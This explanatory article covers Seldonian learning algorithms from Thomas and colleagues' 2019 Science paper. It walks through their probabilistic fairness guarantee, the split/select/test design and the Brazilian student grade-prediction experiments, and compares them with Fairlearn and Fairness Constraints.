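# Seldonian fairness constraints in regression and classification: the grade-prediction experiments of Philip S. Thomas and colleagues

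## What a Seldonian algorithm guarantees

A machine learning algorithm takes in data and returns a model, a rule for making predictions about new cases. In regression the model predicts a number, such as a student's grade average. In classification it predicts a category, such as whether that average will reach 3.0. Regression models are usually scored by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the predictions and the true values. A model with a low error can still predict grades that are too low for women and too high for men. In this example gender is a protected attribute, a personal characteristic that defines the groups the user wants the model to treat fairly.

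A Seldonian algorithm is a learning algorithm that limits how often it returns a model that breaks a constraint, such as one on unfairness. The user chooses both the constraint and the limit. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Science, 2019) introduced the idea. It was written by Philip Thomas, Andrew Barto, Stephen Giguere and Yuriy Brun of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Bruno Castro da Silva of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, and Emma Brunskill of Stanford. They named the algorithms after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Thomas explains in UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees* that Asimov's robots freeze because their laws demand certainty that no human will come to harm, and that Seldon avoids this problem by reasoning about safety in probabilities.

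The authors submitted the paper in November 2016 and resubmitted it in August 2017, and Science published it in November 2019. An August 2017 version, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), by Thomas, Castro da Silva and two colleagues, contains the regression experiment on Brazilian students' grades and a simulation of diabetes treatment, but no classification experiment. Giguere and Brun, who led the classification work, joined the author list later. The Science version includes the classification experiment, with a comparison against two earlier fairness methods.

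### Choosing an algorithm instead of a model

What Thomas and colleagues call the standard approach starts from a set Θ of possible models and an objective function f, and looks for

arg max f(θ) over all θ in Θ.

For regression, f(θ) could be the negative of the mean squared error, so that the best model has the smallest error. Computing f(θ) exactly would require data on the whole population, so the algorithm estimates it from a sample.

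The Seldonian optimisation problem has a similar shape, but the search is over algorithms:

arg max f(a) over all algorithms a, subject to Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the training data, and a(D) is the model that algorithm a returns from D. The user chooses the unfairness measure g so that g(θ) is above zero exactly when model θ counts as unfair. For example, if the user will accept a gap of 0.05 grade points between two groups, g is the size of the gap minus 0.05. The failure probability δ is the highest acceptable chance that the algorithm returns an unfair model. The Seldonian formula describes a good algorithm, which the designer must find before any user supplies data, whereas the standard formula describes a good model, which the algorithm must find. Designers will rarely find the best such algorithm, so Thomas and colleagues ask only for one that meets the constraint while trying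 to optimize f.

### What δ counts

Only the training set D is random inside Pr(·). If we drew 1,000 training sets from the same population and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 100δ% of the runs should produce an unfair model, which is about 50 runs when δ = 0.05.

Thomas and colleagues explain why the 95% guarantee can't be a statement about a particular model. Once a model exists, g(θ) is either above zero or it isn't, so the probability that the model is fair is either 0 or 1, even if nobody knows which. Requiring that probability to be at least 0.95 therefore just means requiring the model to be fair, which doesn't help someone who can't tell which models are fair.

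A more careful variant replaces the probability with a degree of belief. It allows only models that the data support as fair with 95% confidence, then picks the most accurate of them. This fails because the algorithm checks many models. Suppose there are 20 models, all unfair, and each has a 5% chance of looking fair on a random data set. If those chances are independent, at least one model will look fair about 64% of the time, and the algorithm will return an unfair model. In general, the chance of returning an unfair model can be as large as δ times the number of models in Θ, up to a ceiling of 1, and a regression algorithm searches over infinitely many. The 95% confidence holds for each model considered alone, but not for the model the search selects. The constraint therefore has to apply to the model the algorithm returns, which is why the formula contains a(D) rather than θ.

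The definition of g can include a second probability, separate from δ. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a user might consider a tumour classifier safe only if it misses at most 0.1% of malignant tumours. The miss rate is a fixed property of a model, taken over patients, while δ bounds the probability, over training sets, that the algorithm returns a model whose miss rate exceeds 0.1%.

A user can impose several constraints, each with its own δ, but the guarantee applies to each one separately. To guarantee that they all hold at once with a given probability, the user has to write them as a single g. The guarantee also covers only one run. If a user runs the algorithm k times as new data come in, the chance of getting an unfair model at some point can be as high as kδ.

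### Split, select, test

The formula does not dictate how to build the algorithm. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the research group, calls it a common misconception that there is one procedure that is "the" Seldonian algorithm. But the regression and classification algorithms of 2019 share a design, and it has lasted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies it to fine-tuning language models. It goes like this:

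1. Split the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. Candidate selection: use D₁ to pick a single model, the candidate, which should be accurate and likely to pass the test that follows.
3. Safety test: use D₂ to compute an upper bound on the candidate's unfairness g, a number that the true value exceeds with probability at most δ.
4. If the bound is at or below zero, return the candidate. Otherwise return No Solution Found (NSF).

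The guarantee comes entirely from the safety test. Candidate selection can be crude and the algorithm will still be Seldonian, provided that selection never uses D₂. If it did, the 20-models problem would return, because a model chosen partly for looking fair on a set of data looks fairer on those data than it is. The statistical bounds assume that the candidate was chosen without regard to D₂, and splitting the data ensures this.

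A bad candidate makes the algorithm more likely to return NSF. The most accurate model on D₁ often fails the safety test, so candidate selection predicts the test's result by computing the same kind of bound from D₁ but with the sample size of D₂. This prediction tends to be too optimistic because the search uses D₁ repeatedly and overfits to it. To compensate, the tutorial doubles the width of the confidence interval during selection, which it calls a hack. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), which uses the same design, also widens the interval at this step for the same reason.

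### What NSF means

A Seldonian algorithm can return NSF ("No Solution Found") instead of a model. If it had to return a model every time, it could not guarantee fairness, because the user might supply only forty data points or, as UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* mentions, ask for several definitions of fairness that cannot all hold at once. Thomas and colleagues include NSF in the set of possible outputs and define g(NSF) ≤ 0, so declining to return a model never counts as unfair. The rationale is that some way of making the decision usually exists already, and the user can keep using it.

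An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns NSF therefore satisfies every constraint at every δ, so it is Seldonian but useless. Thomas and colleagues rely on the objective f to rule out such an algorithm by giving it a poor score. Satisfying the constraints doesn't show that an algorithm is useful, and how often it returns a model has to be measured separately.

Because NSF runs count as successes, δ limits unfair models as a share of all runs, not as a share of the models returned. If every candidate model is unfair and δ is 0.05, the safety test stops at least 95 in 100 of them, so the guarantee holds, but every model that users receive is unfair. A user who gets a model from an algorithm that nearly always returns NSF should therefore be more suspicious than δ alone would suggest.

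More data usually makes the algorithm more likely to return a model, but not always. According to UMass Amherst's tutorials, the group proved for a similar algorithm that if a model exists that satisfies the constraints with some margin, the probability of returning a model approaches one as the amount of data grows. The tutorials describe the question as open for the simple algorithm above. An NSF result also doesn't indicate why no model was returned. Thomas and colleagues list as future work an algorithm that could tell the user whether the constraints conflict or there is too little data.

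The safety test can only accept or reject a candidate model. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts the model instead. The models are policies, which assign a probability to each possible action. The method starts with a policy known to be safe and an unchecked one optimised for performance, which can come from a third party. It then caps how much more likely the optimised policy can make any action than the safe policy does. Raising the cap moves the result from nearly the safe policy to nearly the optimised one, and data from the safe policy determine how high the cap can go. The method produces a usable policy in cases where a Seldonian algorithm would have returned NSF.

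Prinster and colleagues also offer a different guarantee. They control the expected loss, so harm averaged over data sets stays at or near the user's chosen level. Some data sets may produce a policy that exceeds that level, as long as others offset the excess. A Seldonian guarantee limits how often a violation happens, but not how severe it is. Prinster and colleagues say that neither guarantee dominates the other, which seems right. Theirs is typically less conservative, while the Seldonian one suits a user whose priority is to avoid any violation. Theirs also requires a safe policy to start from, though a user who plans to fall back on existing practice after an NSF relies on something similar.

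### Exact and approximate guarantees

The value of the guarantee depends on the bound used in the safety test. Some bounds, such as Hoeffding's inequality, hold for any distribution of the data as long as the quantity in question has a known range. But they are loose, so an algorithm that relies on them may need an impractical amount of data before it returns a solution. Student's t-test gives a much tighter bound, but it assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is only roughly true for real data.

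Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on an approximation of this kind. Its chance of returning an unfair model is at most about δ, but this bound is not proven for the case at hand. They defend this by pointing out that high-risk medical research uses the same tests. They also say that a designer may not call a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian by declaring it valid only for normally distributed data when its users will have no such data. The regression results on student grades come from quasi-Seldonian algorithms, so the 95% guarantee there is approximate.

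### Who carries the burden

The main argument for Seldonian algorithms is that the people who apply learning algorithms are often experts in medicine or education, not statistics, and the standard approach leaves fairness to them. They can restrict Θ to fair models, but this requires knowing which models are fair. Or they can add a soft constraint, a penalty for unfairness with a weight λ, but the right value of λ depends on the scale of the prediction error, which they don't know in advance. With a Seldonian algorithm, they instead choose the tolerance ε, which is in units they understand, such as grade points.

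Thomas and colleagues support this with a synthetic example. Applicants come from two groups of equal size. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and a résumé score x equals aptitude plus random noise. The best-fitting line is ŷ = ⅔x. An average member of A scores 1 and gets a prediction of ⅔, a third of a point too low. An average member of B gets −⅔, a third too high. The gap in mean error is −0.67 on a scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3. It arises because minimising squared error pulls predictions towards the middle. The records contain no bias, neither group is a minority, the model never sees who belongs to which group, and unlimited data would not remove the gap. Reducing the average gap to 0.1 with a soft constraint requires λ ≈ 4.9. Thomas and colleagues could find this value only by generating 1,000 new training sets for each setting of λ, which no real user can do.

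The example shows that the cause of the gap is hard to guess. It is weaker evidence that a user would miss the gap, since anyone who measured it on held-out data would see it. The Seldonian design makes this check automatic and includes a statistical margin.

The user still has to decide what counts as unfair and how much of it to tolerate. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not give machines morality or human-like values, and that it does not address harms the user never considered. The algorithm offers no protection against harms that the user has not written into g.

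The part of the burden that shifts to the designer is substantial. Giguere describes the difficulties in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (2021), the dissertation he wrote after the Science paper. Data held out for the safety test cannot help train the model, so these algorithms use a given data set less efficiently. The 2019 regression algorithms hold out 80% of the data for the test. It is hard to prove that a bound holds for general definitions of unfairness, and hard to build an interface that lets a non-expert state such a definition. Testing many candidates instead of one would take far more data, so it is very important to choose the single candidate well.

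Giguere also points out that the guarantee covers the population that supplied the training data. It may no longer hold if the mix of people changes after deployment, and in his experiments with shifting student populations, it did not hold for the ordinary Seldonian algorithms. His modified versions kept the guarantee, but they were generally less accurate and needed more data. In some uses, NSF is not an acceptable answer because a decision is required and there is nothing to fall back on. Giguere suggests that an algorithm built specifically for one definition of safety may be better for those uses.

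## Predicting grades: limiting the gap in error between women and men

The regression experiment limits a gap in average error. For a model θ that predicts ŷ when the true value is Y, the discrimination statistic is

d(θ) = E[ŷ − Y | women] − E[ŷ − Y | men],

where E stands for the average over the population. If a model's grade predictions are on average 0.1 too low for women and 0.2 too high for men, d is −0.3. A model can predict higher grades for one group and still have a d of zero, provided that group really does earn higher grades by the same amount. Thomas and colleagues present this as one possible definition of discrimination among many. Their full formula also includes a utility function, so that a user could count an underprediction as worse than an overprediction of the same size, but their experiments use the plain error.

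### Why an impartial method can leave a gap

Least squares regression can treat groups differently even though it doesn't use group membership. In the synthetic job-applicant example, the best line, ŷ = 2x/3, has a d of about −0.67. Its slope is the covariance of résumé score x and aptitude y divided by the variance of x. Across all applicants, aptitude has a variance of 2, half from differences within the groups and half from the distance between the group averages of 1 and −1. The noise in the résumé score raises the variance of x to 3 but leaves the covariance at 2. Thomas and colleagues also fitted lines to 10,000 simulated training sets of 1,000 applicants each, and the average d was again −0.67.

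The underlying problem is that members of A have, on average, one point more aptitude than members of B with the same résumé score, because more of a B member's score is luck. A rule that uses only the score has to give them the same prediction, and least squares puts it somewhere between the two groups' averages. Replacing the line with a curve doesn't help, because the most accurate rule of any shape, which is slightly curved here, leaves almost the same gap.

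Fitting a separate line to each group would remove the gap in this example, but Thomas and colleagues list three conditions for that to work. First, each new applicant's group must be known, and résumés often omit it. Second, there must be enough data. In another simulation, with differently shaped groups and only five people from each, separate lines gave an average d of 0.42. Third, the user must care about the plain error, because with a different utility function separate lines can leave a gap even with unlimited data.

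A single line can also close the gap, but with a larger mean squared error. With slope s, d is 2s − 2 and the mean squared error is 3s² − 4s + 2. Bringing d within 0.1 of zero takes a slope of at least 0.95, which raises the mean squared error from 0.67 to 0.91.

### The student data and the constraint

The real data cover 43,303 Brazilian students and, according to the 2017 version by Thomas and colleagues, come from an evaluation of Brazil's quota system. Each student's record contains nine entrance-exam scores, a grade average over the first three semesters on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A), and the student's gender (female or male). The linear models predict the grade average as a weighted sum of the exam scores. Gender is not an input, so two students with the same scores get the same prediction. The Seldonian algorithms still need gender during training to measure d.

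The constraint requires |d(θ)| to be at most ε = 0.05 grade points, with a failure probability δ of 0.05. The unfairness measure is therefore g(θ) = |d(θ)| − 0.05.

We can also write d as the gap in average predictions minus the gap in average grades. The grades are fixed, and for a weighted sum the gap in average predictions depends only on the weights and the differences between women's and men's average exam scores. An algorithm that doesn't use gender as an input can change d only by changing the weights. If d is negative, the algorithm has to give more weight to the exams on which women do relatively well to bring d closer to zero.

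### Three algorithms and two bounds

Thomas and colleagues built three linear regression algorithms for this constraint. Each splits the data, selects a candidate and tests it. Non-discriminatory linear regression (NDLR) uses Hoeffding's inequality in the safety test and is Seldonian. Quasi-non-discriminatory linear regression (QNDLR) uses Student's t-test and is quasi-Seldonian. QNDLR(λ) adds a soft constraint to QNDLR's candidate selection.

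All three put 20% of the data in D₁ for candidate selection and 80% in D₂ for the safety test. The test needs a set of independent values whose average estimates d. To get them, the algorithm pairs the first woman in D₂ with the first man, the second woman with the second man, and so on until one group runs out. For each pair it computes

Zᵢ = (error for the woman) − (error for the man).

The average of these values, Z̄, is an unbiased estimate of d. Each upper bound is Z̄ plus a margin. With n pairs, the bounds are:

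- Hoeffding: Z̄ + b √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)
- t-test: Z̄ + t s / √n

Here b is the width of the range in which Zᵢ can fall, and s is the standard deviation of the Zᵢ in the sample. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.96 when δ is 0.05 and n is large.

Since the constraint limits the gap in both directions, the algorithm computes the bound once for the Zᵢ and once for their negatives, and returns the model only if the larger result is at most ε. Each bound may fail with probability δ/2, which is why the formulas contain 2/δ, and the probability that at least one fails is at most δ. This is more cautious than necessary, because a model can't be unfair in both directions at once. The algorithm returns an unfair model only if the bound for the direction in which it is unfair fails, and the probability of that is at most δ/2 (2.5%) rather than δ (5%).

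The choice of bound matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety test has 17,000 pairs, close to the most that 80% of the students could supply. If predictions stay between 0 and 4, each error lies between −4 and 4, and the difference between two errors lies between −8 and 8, a range of 16 points. Hoeffding's margin is then 16 × √(ln 40 / 34,000), or about 0.17. With a tolerance of 0.05, the test can't pass even if the average errors for women and men in D₂ match exactly. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 190,000 pairs.

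If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.1, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.8 grade points per student, the t-test's margin is 1.96 × 1.1 / √17,000, or about 0.017. A candidate then passes if its measured gap is no more than about 0.033. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin because it must hold for every distribution within the range, even one in which differences of 8 points in both directions are common, while the t-test uses the observed spread. This is probably why Thomas and colleagues ran only QNDLR and QNDLR(λ) on the student data.

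Candidate selection searches over weights by gradient descent. While the predicted bound is above ε, the model's score is worse than any possible squared error and improves as the bound falls. Once the predicted bound is at or below ε, the score is the mean squared error on D₁. The search takes much more computation than ordinary least squares, which Thomas and colleagues say could be a concern for very large data sets.

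QNDLR minimises only squared error once the gap is within the tolerance ε, so with plenty of data it tends to return models whose gap is just under ε. QNDLR(λ) favours smaller gaps by adding λ times a measure of the gap to the score it minimises. A bad choice of λ can reduce accuracy or lead to NSF, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee, because QNDLR(λ) uses the same safety test.

The same procedure works if the user replaces Zᵢ with any other quantity that the algorithm can compute from the data and whose average is an unbiased estimate of g. For example, a user who wanted equal average predictions for women and men would replace the difference in errors with the difference in predictions.

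### Results on the student data

For comparison, Thomas and colleagues ran ordinary linear regression, a neural network with ten hidden neurons, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and linear regression with a soft constraint. They predicted each student's grade average after training on all the other students (leave-one-out cross-validation), then computed d from all 43,303 predictions.

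| Method | Discrimination statistic |
| --- | --- |
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Soft constraint, λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Soft constraint, λ = 1 | −0.04 |
| QNDLR | 0.03 |
| QNDLR(0.1) | 0.03 |
| QNDLR(1) | 0.01 |

The first three methods can fit very different shapes, yet their gaps are almost identical. This suggests that the gaps have the same cause as in the job-applicant example, rather than coming from a poor choice of model. Women earn higher grades than men with the same exam scores, and a model that doesn't use gender has to predict a grade in between.

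A gap of 0.27 on a four-point scale could move an applicant past many others, because the students' averages cluster towards the upper end. UMass Amherst notes that a university could use predictions like these to filter applications, much as employers already filter résumés.

The three quasi-Seldonian variants kept the gap within 0.05 and never returned NSF. Thomas and colleagues print these results without a minus sign, but the gaps for QNDLR and QNDLR(0.1) probably still disfavor women, because a search for low squared error should stop at the edge of the tolerance nearest to −0.28. Thomas and colleagues also mention that QNDLR(0.1) still overpredicted men's grades by more than 0.025 on average.

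The size of the gap is also consistent with QNDLR's design. During candidate selection, QNDLR doubles the t-test's margin, but it calculates that margin from the number of people in D₂, whereas the safety test uses the number of pairs. With the numbers from the illustration, the search would use a margin of about 0.023, which allows a gap of up to about 0.027.

The quasi-Seldonian models had a slightly higher mean squared error than the standard ones. Thomas and colleagues warn that readers often misunderstand their chart of average errors, in which QNDLR's bars are close to zero for both women and men. Positive and negative errors cancel in an average, so short bars don't mean that QNDLR predicted individual students' grades more accurately.

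### Choosing ε and choosing λ

The soft constraint with λ = 1 also kept the gap within the tolerance, so it's fair to ask what the Seldonian design adds. Soft-constrained regression minimises

mean squared error + λ|d|,

with both terms measured on the training data. On the student data λ = 1 removed most of the gap and λ = 0.1 removed almost none of it, which a user could not have known in advance. λ sets how much squared error the user will accept for each point by which the gap shrinks, so the right value depends on how quickly the error rises as the gap closes. A user can choose ε, a number of grade points, before looking at any data.

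The right λ also changes from one problem to the next. The job-applicant simulation needed λ ≈ 4.9 for a gap of 0.1, which is hard to explain because the formula above suggests that λ = 0.85 should be enough. With unlimited data, the slope of the fitted line is 2/3 + λ/3 until it reaches 1. Their code may have scaled the penalty differently. If so, a value of λ means little outside the program that uses it, which supports their argument.

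A user could instead try several values of λ and check each model's gap on held-out data. But this tests many models on the same data, so the chosen model's measured gap may be small only by chance. Without a margin, the user also can't tell whether a measured gap of 0.04 reflects a true gap of 0.03 or 0.06. In the illustration above, a model with a measured gap of 0.04 would fail the safety test, because 0.04 + 0.017 is more than 0.05. Thomas and colleagues conclude from their error bars that the soft constraint with λ = 1 would exceed the tolerance more than 5% of the time.

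### How often the method fails

The 43,303 runs, none of which returned NSF, are weaker evidence for the guarantee than their number suggests. Any two of the training sets have all but one of their students in common, so the runs are close to being one observation. The failure probability δ applies to fresh draws of the training data, and here there was only one draw. The runs do give a fair measurement of the gap for that draw, since each prediction comes from a model trained without that student. With the spread assumed in the illustration, the standard error of the measured gap is under 0.01, so a result of 0.03 is good evidence that the constraint held on this data set.

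In the job-applicant simulation, Thomas and colleagues could measure how often the algorithms fail, because they could generate new training sets and calculate the true d of every model. They ran 200 trials with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, on training sets of 100 to 1 million applicants. NDLR never returned an unfair model, but it needed about 300,000 applicants to return a model in more than half of the trials. QNDLR needed about 10,000, and its failure rate stayed below 5%. Soft-constrained regression always returned a model, but the model often broke the constraint on small training sets, even when λ was set so that the average gap was about right.

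If NDLR's true failure rate were above about 1.5%, 200 trials without a failure would be unlikely. But a run that ends in NSF can't count as a failure, so we can learn little from this record about the smaller training sets, where NDLR rarely or never returned a model.

In the 2017 version, Thomas and colleagues ran 2,000 trials and gave different figures, about 500,000 applicants for NDLR and only 1,500 for QNDLR. The later figure for QNDLR is more believable, because with 1,500 applicants the safety test has at most 600 pairs and the t-test's margin is about 0.11, which exceeds the tolerance.

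The simulation also doesn't test the approximation that makes QNDLR quasi-Seldonian. Aptitude and noise both follow normal distributions, so the Zᵢ do too, and the t-test's assumption holds exactly. The omission probably matters little for the student data, because an average over roughly 17,000 pairs is very close to normal even when individual errors are not. It would matter more if the data included only a few dozen women or men.

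## Predicting who reaches a 3.0 average: five fairness definitions and two earlier methods

In their second experiment on the student data, Thomas and colleagues predicted whether a student's grade average is at least 3.0, rather than the average itself. They used five definitions of fairness to show that a Seldonian algorithm isn't limited to one definition. They also compared their classifiers with two earlier fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints.

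### Five definitions

A positive prediction is a prediction that the student will reach 3.0. The definitions compare women (W) and men (M) on three rates:

- PR, the positive rate: the share of all students in the group who get a positive prediction.
- FNR, the false negative rate: among students who do reach 3.0, the share who get a negative prediction.
- FPR, the false positive rate: among students who don't reach 3.0, the share who get a positive prediction.

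The five constraints are:

- Disparate impact: min(PR(W)/PR(M), PR(M)/PR(W)) ≥ 0.8
- Demographic parity: |PR(W) − PR(M)| ≤ 0.15
- Equal opportunity: |FNR(W) − FNR(M)| ≤ 0.2
- Predictive equality: |FPR(W) − FPR(M)| ≤ 0.2
- Equalized odds: |FNR(W) − FNR(M)| + |FPR(W) − FPR(M)| ≤ 0.35

The 0.8 comes from a rule of thumb in US employment law. Thomas and colleagues trace the rule to a 1971 California committee. Under it, an employer who hires 50% of its male applicants must hire at least 40% of its female applicants. Thomas and colleagues chose the other limits only for illustration.

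The limit for demographic parity is uncertain. The supplement to the Science paper gives 0.15, but Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E*, an undated rerun of the experiment by the same research group, gives 0.2 as the original value. The sum in the equalized odds constraint also comes from the tutorial; the supplement gives only the limit for that constraint.

Disparate impact and demographic parity use the same two rates but can disagree. Positive rates of 0.10 and 0.05 satisfy demographic parity, because they differ by only 0.05, but fail disparate impact, because their ratio is 0.5. Rates of 0.90 and 0.73 have an acceptable ratio of 0.81 but differ by 0.17, which exceeds a limit of 0.15 but not a limit of 0.2. Equalized odds limits the sum of the gaps in the two error rates, so a model with a gap of 0.19 in each satisfies both equal opportunity and predictive equality but fails equalized odds, because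 the gaps add up to 0.38.

A classifier that gives everyone a positive prediction satisfies all five constraints, because its rates are the same for women and men, so a fair model always exists in this experiment. An NSF result therefore means only that the algorithm didn't find a model it could verify as fair with the data it had.

### From a typed expression to a bound

The user types the constraint as a formula. In the tutorial, demographic parity is `abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.2`.

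The regression algorithms needed an unbiased estimate of g, which a ratio of two rates doesn't have. The classification algorithm therefore bounds each rate separately and then combines the bounds. Giguere describes a general version of the procedure:

1. Parse the formula into a tree whose end points are numbers and rates.
2. For each rate, compute a confidence interval from the students in D₂ to whom it applies, such as the women who reached 3.0.
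3. Work up the tree, computing at each operation the smallest and largest values that the intervals below it allow.
4. Use the upper end of the final interval as the bound on g.

If the formula contains k rates, each interval may fail with probability at most δ/k, so all k hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, disparate impact needs two intervals at 97.5% confidence, and equalized odds needs four at 98.75%.

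Suppose the interval for one group's positive rate is 0.50 to 0.54 and the other's is 0.60 to 0.66. The midpoints give a ratio of 0.83, which would satisfy disparate impact. But the lowest ratio the intervals allow is 0.50/0.66, or 0.76, so the safety test rejects the model. With more data, the intervals might narrow to 0.515–0.525 and 0.625–0.635. The lowest ratio is then 0.81, and the model passes.

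Narrowing the intervals enough takes a lot of data when the model is close to the limit. For measured rates of 0.52 and 0.63, the t-test would need about 16,000 students of each gender, and Hoeffding's inequality would need about 28,000. For rates of 0.60 and 0.63, the t-test would need about 420 of each gender and Hoeffding's inequality about 770. When data are scarce, candidate selection therefore has to find a model much fairer than the constraint requires, and such a model may be less accurate.

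The bounds can also be wider than necessary, because interval arithmetic assumes that every rate could take its worst value at once, even when this is impossible because the rates are related. Giguere tested the procedure on records of 5,278 people convicted of crimes, comparing white and non-white people under versions of the same five definitions. For each definition, he drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 records and computed the bound on a fixed model's unfairness. The bound was above the true value at least 95% of the time in every case. For equalized odds, the bounds were loose even with the t-test.

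### What the earlier methods guarantee

Fairlearn is software based on Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues' *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018). The method works like a soft constraint, except that the algorithm sets the penalty weights and the user only chooses a tolerance. It trains a classifier, checks which constraints the classifier breaks on the training data, and raises the weights on those constraints. The weights determine a penalty for each possible prediction about each person, and the algorithm trains the next classifier to minimise the total penalty. Under demographic parity, for example, the penalty for positive predictions rises for a group that gets too many of them. After many rounds, the algorithm returns a randomised classifier, which picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each prediction.

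Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the classifier their method returns is nearly as accurate as the best fair classifier and exceeds each fairness limit by at most a certain amount. For most types of classifier, that amount shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the relevant group. The guarantee limits the size of a violation but not the probability of one. With little data, the permitted excess is large, but Fairlearn still returns a classifier.

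The two approaches also adjust for sampling error in opposite directions. In their theory, Agarwal and colleagues loosen the fairness limit applied to the training data by a margin, so that an unrepresentative sample doesn't rule out the best fair classifier. A Seldonian safety test tightens the limit by a margin to avoid accepting an unfair classifier that looks fair only because of the sample.

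Fairness Constraints is a method for limiting disparate impact. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, point out that the ratio of positive rates is hard to optimise directly. It is not a convex function of the model's weights, so a search can get stuck, and it doesn't change at all until somebody's prediction flips. They replace it with a covariance:

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) ≤ c

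Here zᵢ is 0 or 1 depending on the person's group, z̄ is its average, and d(xᵢ) is the person's signed distance from the decision boundary, which is positive when the prediction is positive. The training problem is then convex, so the algorithm can find the classifier with the lowest training loss for any c.

The covariance measures the gap between the two groups' average distances, but equal averages don't imply equal positive rates. Suppose four women have distances of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four men have distances of −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero, but 75% of the women and only 25% of the men get a positive prediction.

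Zafar and colleagues found that a smaller c brought the ratio of positive rates closer to 1. They state that they only observed this relationship and that an exact conversion would depend on the classifier and the data. A user who wants a ratio of at least 0.8 therefore can't tell in advance which c to choose, just as with λ. The limit also applies only to the training data, with no allowance for sampling error, so it doesn't cap the chance of an unfair model either.

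### The experiment and its results

Thomas and colleagues tested two classifiers, a Seldonian one that uses Hoeffding's inequality and a quasi-Seldonian one that uses the t-test. Both use CMA-ES, an optimiser that needs only the score of each model it tries, to find a candidate model. They compared these classifiers with Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and standard methods such as logistic regression. All the models were linear, and none used gender to make predictions.

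Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials for each training size, with δ = 0.05. In each trial, they drew a random training set and then a larger evaluation set from the remaining students. A model counted as a failure if it broke the constraint on the evaluation set.

This is a better test of the failure probability than the 43,303 regression runs, which used almost identical training sets. The evaluation set was larger than the training set, so each training set contained less than half of the students. Two training sets of the same size would share at most about half of their members on average.

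Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers kept their failure rates below 5% for all five definitions and every training size. The standard methods usually returned unfair models, no matter how much data they had. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints did well in some settings, but each violated the constraint under some definitions and training sizes. With small training sets, they often failed even on the definitions they were built to enforce (demographic parity, among others, for Fairlearn and disparate impact for Fairness Constraints).

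The Seldonian classifiers were reliable, but when data were scarce they sometimes had low accuracy and low solution rates. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this in the supplement, though they write in the main paper that there were no significant losses of accuracy. With enough data, both classifiers consistently returned models about as accurate as the best alternatives, many of which were unfair. Thomas and colleagues describe the two classifiers as preliminary and expect tighter bounds and better candidate selection to reduce the data they need.

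### How even the comparison was

The two earlier methods and five definitions made ten pairings, but only three matched a method with a definition it was set up to enforce. Fairness Constraints targets only disparate impact. The Fairlearn code available then covered demographic parity and equalized odds, so Thomas and colleagues used equalized odds as a stand-in for the other three definitions. They acknowledge this and say they report every pairing to show when each method happens to work.

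The gap in Fairlearn's coverage was partly a limitation of the code, since Agarwal and colleagues' method can also express equal opportunity and predictive equality. Equalized odds is a reasonable substitute for those two definitions because a strict enough limit on both error rates also limits each rate individually.

Equalized odds is a poor substitute for disparate impact. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of the other reach 3.0, and a classifier has false negative and false positive rates of 20% in both groups. The classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly, but it predicts that 62% of the first group and 44% of the second will reach 3.0, a ratio of 0.71.

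For the three definitions with a stand-in, Thomas and colleagues ran Fairlearn with tolerances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. With a tolerance of 1.0, Fairlearn is in effect an ordinary classifier, because two rates can't differ by more than 1. They used the same three values for the covariance limit c in Fairness Constraints. The fairest way to test either method is to look at its strictest setting rather than the whole set of curves.

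The larger imbalance is that the Seldonian classifiers could return NSF, which never counts as a failure, while Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints had to return a model in every trial, even when the training set was tiny.

Adding a safety test to the earlier methods would give them the same option and the same cap on the failure rate. Thomas and colleagues suggest using Fairlearn as a component of a Seldonian algorithm, but they didn't run that combination. The experiment is therefore good evidence for adding a safety test, but provides little evidence on whether their candidate selection is better than Fairlearn's.

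### Other general methods

Thomas and colleagues also argue that existing fairness methods don't let users choose from a broad enough class of definitions. This claim was too strong by 2019, because *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) had already described a single algorithm for a large class of definitions. The algorithm accepts constraints that require the lowest group's rate to be at least a fraction τ of the highest group's. With positive rates and τ = 0.8, this is the disparate impact constraint in the student experiment.

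Their algorithm also handles predictive parity, which compares how often positive predictions are correct in each group. Fairlearn's method can't express this because it requires groups that are fixed before training, and the classifier determines who receives a positive prediction. Zafar and colleagues had extended the covariance approach to error rates in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016). That version would have matched three of the five definitions more closely, but Thomas and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

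A typed formula is still more flexible, since it can combine any number of rates with ordinary arithmetic. The more important difference is that Celis and colleagues guarantee an approximately optimal classifier, whereas a Seldonian algorithm guarantees a limit on how often training produces an unfair one.

Thomas and colleagues similarly say that recent fairness methods for regression offer neither a choice of definition nor a guarantee of avoiding unfair behaviour. The claim about choice was already becoming outdated when they published it in November 2019. *Fair Regression* (2019), which had appeared in May, offers regression algorithms that use the same kind of reduction as Fairlearn and cover more than one definition.

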